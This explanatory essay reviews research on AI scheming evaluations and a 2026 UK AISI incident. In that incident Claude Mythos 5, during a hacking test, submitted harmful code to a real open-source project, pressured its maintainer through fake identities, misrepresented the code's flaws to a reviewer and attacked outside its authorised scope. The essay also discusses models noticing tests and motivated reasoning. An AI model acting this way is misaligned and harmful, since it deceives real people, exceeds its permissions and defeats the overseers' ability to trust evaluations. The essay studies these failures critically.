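Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their tests. They rewrote the scenarios until some appeared, in some cases trying around a dozen changes. This creates a risk of circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to choose what to study and to measure it.

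The term comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, examined 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 42 percent of them. To show how misleading this can be, they took a common method for working out from brain activity which task a person was doing, and let it choose the most responsive parts of the brain using all the data, including the part reserved for testing. The method then appeared to identify the task more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and it did equally well on random numbers.

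The same thing can happen with threats to an AI. Suppose each version of a scenario can be run with or without a threat. In either case, the model's rate of misbehaviour is equally likely to be 0 or 10 percent, and the rate with the threat is independent of the rate without it. Threats then make no difference on average. But if a researcher keeps rewriting the threatening scenario until the rate is 10 percent, and then removes the threat, the rate falls to 5 percent on average, so the threat seems to have doubled the rate.

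This is an example of regression to the mean, in which results chosen for being extreme tend to be less extreme when measured again. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) recommends fixing the criteria before seeing the data, or using one dataset to choose and another to test.

Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the risk by trying each rewrite on random combinations of settings and randomly chosen models. They acknowledge that most of these combinations included a conflict, so a rewrite that worked only with a conflict was more likely to be kept than one that worked only without it. This would exaggerate the effect of conflict, though they don't think it is a major problem.

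*SchemeArena* is more exposed to selection bias. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model schemed in it when given a long-term goal and a hint to pursue it. They later removed the goal and the hint from the same scenarios and concluded that explicit goals were the strongest driver of scheming. Selecting scenarios this way would by itself cause some drop in scheming when the goal and hint were removed. It probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because adding a goal sharply increased scheming in all five models they tested.

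These precautions also can't show how models behave in ordinary workplaces, where nobody has repeatedly rewritten the situation to elicit their worst behaviour.

### Models that suspected a test

Some models wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, this was common only in recent Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5 did it in 30 percent of the runs they checked, with rates from 2 percent in one environment to 69 percent in another.

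A model that suspects it is being tested can distort the results by behaving better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is at stake. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised that it was being tested and said it would not play along. The judge counted this as unsanctioned behaviour because the model never passed the security alert to a human.

Goal conflicts also multiplied the Claude 4.5 models' odds of being suspicious by up to about 2. Some of the effect of conflict on their behaviour might therefore come from suspicion, but the data were too weak to show how much. In *AM-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid suspicion by letting agents discover threats while working through emails and documents. Because an agent may miss a threat, they also checked whether its reasoning mentioned the threat.

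### Innocent reasons for reacting to conflict

Much of the evidence that capable models are more sensitive to goal conflict comes from one environment. In it, a director asks an assistant to email a colleague and argue against an imminent purchase of computer chips. The unsanctioned act is failing to send the email. The newest Claude models in the study almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but often didn't when there was one.

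Their reasons were often respectable. In one transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that the company's leaders had already approved the purchase and that it had been instructed to protect the company's interests. It then wrote to the director, listing the risks and asking whether to go ahead. A good human assistant might well do the same, though the researchers had tried to make the decision too urgent for the model to ask first.

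Järviniemi and colleagues repeated their analysis without the four environments where the behaviour was most open to an innocent explanation. The effects of goal instructions and goal conflicts became much smaller in the two more capable groups of models, and strategic factors explained less of those models' behaviour. The results for the two less capable groups hardly changed. The apparent trend with capability is therefore weak evidence that more capable models are more inclined to work against people.

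Another of the four environments seems to have measured capacity or carelessness more than willingness. Models had to review records of other AI runs for cheating and recommend whether to release the system. In 7,107 of 7,118 runs, Llama 3.3 70B recommended release despite the cheating. But many models had not read all the records.

### What the twelve factors leave unexplained

A strategic share of 55 percent means 55 percent of what the equation explains, and the equation leaves much of the behaviour unexplained. To estimate how much, the researchers ran some combinations of settings 30 times each. They used the approximate rate of the behaviour in each combination to estimate how well anyone could predict it from the settings. Some unpredictability, or entropy, always remains because models choose their words partly at random.

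An expanded equation with details specific to each environment explained, on average, about half of the explainable entropy. The 12 factors alone often explained much less. If they explained 40 percent, for example, a strategic share of 55 percent would be only 22 percent of the explainable entropy. These estimates are rough, and one was above 100 percent, but they suggest that much of the models' behaviour depends on interactions or on details that nobody coded.

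### When a response to circumstances shows a disposition

All 12 factors are circumstances, so the strategic share doesn't show how much behaviour comes from circumstance and how much from character. Character is reflected in a model's starting level and in how strongly it responds to each factor. As with the children's if-then profiles, a reliable response to conflict is a disposition of the model, even though the conflict itself is a circumstance.

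It is harder to establish what the model is disposed to do. Turner (2026) points out in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* that reality limits which plans are available, but an AI's choice among them depends on its psychology. The same response to conflict could come from a model that wants to defeat its operators or from one that stops to check when its instructions contradict each other. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they have no explicit model of what the AI systems believed or were aiming for, and that their results therefore give no direct evidence on this.

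Some patterns would still favour one explanation over another. A model that was trying to defeat its operators should respond to conflict in many environments, and its behaviour should depend on whether the act would succeed. It should also respond more to a threat than to an equally prominent but harmless contradiction, such as the one about desserts. The study provides good evidence that models respond to goal conflict in the same direction across environments, though not necessarily to the same degree. It provides little evidence that the chance of success affects their behaviour, and it didn't test whether they respond more to threats than to harmless contradictions. Their strong response to instructions against misaligned acts is also evidence of a disposition, in this case a fairly obedient one.

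A disposition needn't be strategic. Adding irrelevant material made Anthropic's models more likely to act in unsanctioned ways and Meta's models less likely, while Google's hardly changed. Because the effects go in opposite directions, no change of scale would remove this interaction. The scenarios were the same, so the explanation must lie in the models. The models may differ in capacity rather than character, because a model that loses track of a long list of emails can overlook an opportunity to misbehave as easily as a warning it should have passed on.

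## Explaining one AI testing incident by replaying it

The assistants in those simulated workplaces could not harm anyone. In July 2026, a model acted against real people during a different test at the same institute. Researchers tried to find out why by putting copies of the model back in the same position.

The model was Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of hacking skill in which models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The institute ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations outside the network. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35.

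In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means and turned to a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted harmful code and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The news site XenoSpectrum reports in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) that when a reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an honest mistake, pretended to fix them and tried to add the harmful code again. Nobody accepted the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

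On 23 October 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* and UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give UK AISI's methods and figures in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

### Restarting from the model's notes

An AI agent on a long task eventually runs out of room for its full history, so it writes a summary and continues from that. Järviniemi and colleagues produced such a summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code. They replaced misleading words, such as "personas" used to refer to real people, and then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets and that the attack would have consequences for real people.

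Copies of Mythos 5 then resumed the task from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. Another AI system simulated the outside world's responses, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers tested nine different numbers of clarifications, from 0 to 16, with 25 runs each, for a total of 225 runs per model. They counted the attack as continuing if the model completed, attempted or prepared another harmful act against the maintainer.

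The clarifications did not lower Mythos 5's rate of attack, and it continued in all 25 runs that included 16 clarifications. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the model to undo what it had already done. With this section, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of Anthropic's own replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models.

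These rates are much higher than in the original test, where only 21 percent of Mythos 5's runs included any unsanctioned action. The difference probably comes from where each replay starts. When a replay begins just before the model submits the harmful code, the model has already given up on permitted methods, found the project and prepared its attack. Starting later therefore makes the act look more inevitable. XenoSpectrum describes a similar pattern, in which recognising the harm early reduced attacks, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

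### Open internet, no filters and a faulty task

The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people. Some runs also had faulty instructions that put the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that in 7 of the 10 Mythos 5 runs with this fault, the model tried to attack the forbidden route anyway. But UK AISI found that models also took unsanctioned action in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the fault can't be the whole explanation.

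Internet access was clearly necessary, since without it the model could not have reached the maintainer. But all seven models had access, and only 1 of the 79 runs with the other six led to unsanctioned action. Access therefore explains how the attack was possible much better than it explains why Mythos 5 was the model that attempted it. (The comparison would be less fair if Mythos 5 received more than its share of the faulty instructions.)

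Claude's circumstances gave it a better excuse in four other incidents, which Anthropic reviewed in September 2026. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The general instructions that Järviniemi and colleagues reproduce from the institute's test include no such statement.

The replays tested few of these circumstances. The filters stayed off in every reported replay. The institute mainly varied the information in the summary and the explicit prohibition. Changing the information had no visible effect on whether Mythos 5 attacked, but the prohibition had a very large effect.

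Even the result about information should be interpreted carefully. The edited summary still listed further steps against the project as things to do next, so the model's notes contained both a recommendation to attack and reasons against it. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that a prohibition would normally come from the developer or the user rather than a summary, and that the model might have followed it more reliably if it had.

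### Whether the model knew

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether Mythos 5 attacked because it failed to work out that the maintainer was real, which would be a failure of capacity. They gave copies of the model the same edited summaries, but asked them questions instead of letting them resume the task. Given about four clarifications, these copies said more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. Copies that resumed the task with the same information still attacked.

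This is good evidence against simple ignorance in the replays, because the model could reach the right judgement from the information it had. It doesn't show that the model had reached that judgement in July. Without clarifications, it often answered that the maintainer was simulated. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage from its original reasoning in which it judged that the software platform was "genuinely real", although it went on to treat the developers as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 may well have been mistaken in July, but the replays suggest that correcting the mistake would not have stopped it.

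That conclusion assumes the correction lasted. The researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 runs with 16 clarifications, and as the attack went on, it increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't seem to explain the change. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen and judged that the evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 runs, for a link in 1, and neither way in 6.

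Many of the model's arguments were poor. It often took a file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, even though many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes argued that the date, 2026, showed that the environment was artificial, but Anthropic had released the model in June of that year. It also argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of it, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

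Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", because every clearly invalid argument they found supported carrying on, and because less capable Anthropic models used fewer such arguments. But a model could make one-sided errors without a motive. Most things in a hacking exercise really are staged, and a model that assumed this too readily would also make all its mistakes in one direction. A model that correctly answers that the maintainer is real would also have little reason to give bad arguments that the maintainer is not. The drift during the attack is better evidence of motivated reasoning, since a fixed assumption about exercises would not grow stronger as evidence against it came in.

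### Willing to harm, or not considering it

The case for character rests mainly on the clarifications. If a model attacks as often when its notes describe the target as a real, unrelated person, then concern for that person apparently does not govern its behaviour. The false identities and the false explanation to the reviewer also look dishonest, though how serious this was depends partly on whether the model knew that these people were real, because deceiving a character in an exercise is much less serious than deceiving a real person.

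The model does not seem to have aimed to deceive people. According to UK AISI, nobody told it to deceive, and the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues also think any bias in its reasoning was probably towards completing the task. This explanation still involves character, because a readiness to deceive strangers to finish a task is a fact about what the model is willing to do. But that trait is different from malice or a taste for lying, and would show up in different situations.

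In many runs, the model may not have considered the harm. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 percent of the attacking runs in the replays included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A model can therefore have the ability to recognise harm and not use it. Brink similarly says that when Milgram's participants failed to use an ability, this doesn't show that they lacked it.

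Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may have carried over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. They had no detailed information about the training, so this is a guess. If it is right, the model's caution was a narrow disposition, like Doris's example of being helpful when not in a hurry.

A sentence saying that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets did not stop Mythos 5, but a section telling it not to attack usually did. This looks more like a disposition to do whatever the task seems to require until someone forbids it than a settled aim of causing harm.

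### What a replay can establish about one act

Milgram tested different people in each condition, so his percentages only loosely constrain what any one participant would have done in another condition. In a replay, researchers can restart the same network from the same record as often as they like. They can measure how often the act recurs when nothing changes and how often it still occurs after a particular change.

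If every run continues without the prohibition and 12 percent continue with it, there is an 88 percent probability that the prohibition would have prevented the continuation. This is a single figure, unlike the range for Milgram's participants, because no run would have stopped without the prohibition. But the 12 percent comes from only 3 of 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 3 and 31 percent. The researchers also added the prohibition on top of all 16 clarifications, so the 88 percent figure doesn't show how well it would have worked alone.

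Replays don't show what share of the incident was due to the model and what share to its situation. Cutting the internet connection would have kept the attack from reaching the maintainer. Using Claude Opus 5.5 instead would probably have prevented that too, since that model did not attack in any of the institute's replays. Either change alone would have been enough, so their separate effects add up to more than the whole effect, as with the email assistant.

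A change that fails by itself may still matter in combination with another. The clarifications didn't stop Mythos 5 while its notes still contained a plan of attack. Deleting the plan without adding the clarifications might not have stopped it either, but doing both might have. Researchers would have to replay the incident with both changes to find out, and a single incident has far more possible combinations of changes than anyone can run.

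The replayed model may also suspect that its surroundings are fake, which the original model had less reason to do. In only 9 percent of the replays, Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning whether the responses to its actions were simulated, so such suspicion is unlikely to explain its results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra suspected a simulation so often that Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis.

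### Other models in the same position

Researchers can also replay the same record with different models. All seven models in the institute's main comparison except Opus 5.5 frequently continued the attack in replays where, if asked, they said that it would harm a real person. The gap between answers and conduct depended partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

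This comparison is somewhat unfair to Mythos 5. Researchers chose the record because Mythos 5 had behaved unusually badly in it, and another model might have done worse in a different situation. So the institute also built 100 new simulated scenarios, in which each model began with a summary of failed attempts at a hacking challenge. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

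| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
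| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same rate, but apparently for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or not allowed, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would be difficult. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often if attacking were easier. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be an underestimate because the model ran out of room for its history in 153 of its 200 runs.

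Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while the institute can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment (whether it acts as people intend) was being tested in only 2 percent of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. When the researchers asked afterwards what the test was for, Mythos 5 gave alignment as at least part of the purpose 45 percent of the time. As with the harm to the maintainer, it often seems to have been able to work out something it did not consider during the task.

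Both explanations could be true, since training might make a model more careful about outsiders and also quicker to notice that a situation looks staged. But the explanations predict different behaviour outside tests, because a model that holds back only when it suspects a test may attack when it doesn't suspect one. Every model was given the same scenarios, but a model that thinks it is being tested is in a different situation, in Lewin's sense, from one that thinks it has been given an ordinary hacking challenge.

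Suspecting a simulation could make a model more likely to attack, because the attack would seem harmless, while suspecting an alignment test could have the opposite effect. In 89 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra concluded that the responses to its actions were fabricated, so its 32 percent attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that evaluators treat such attacks as important evidence. In the July incident, Mythos 5 also called its targets simulated, but they were real.
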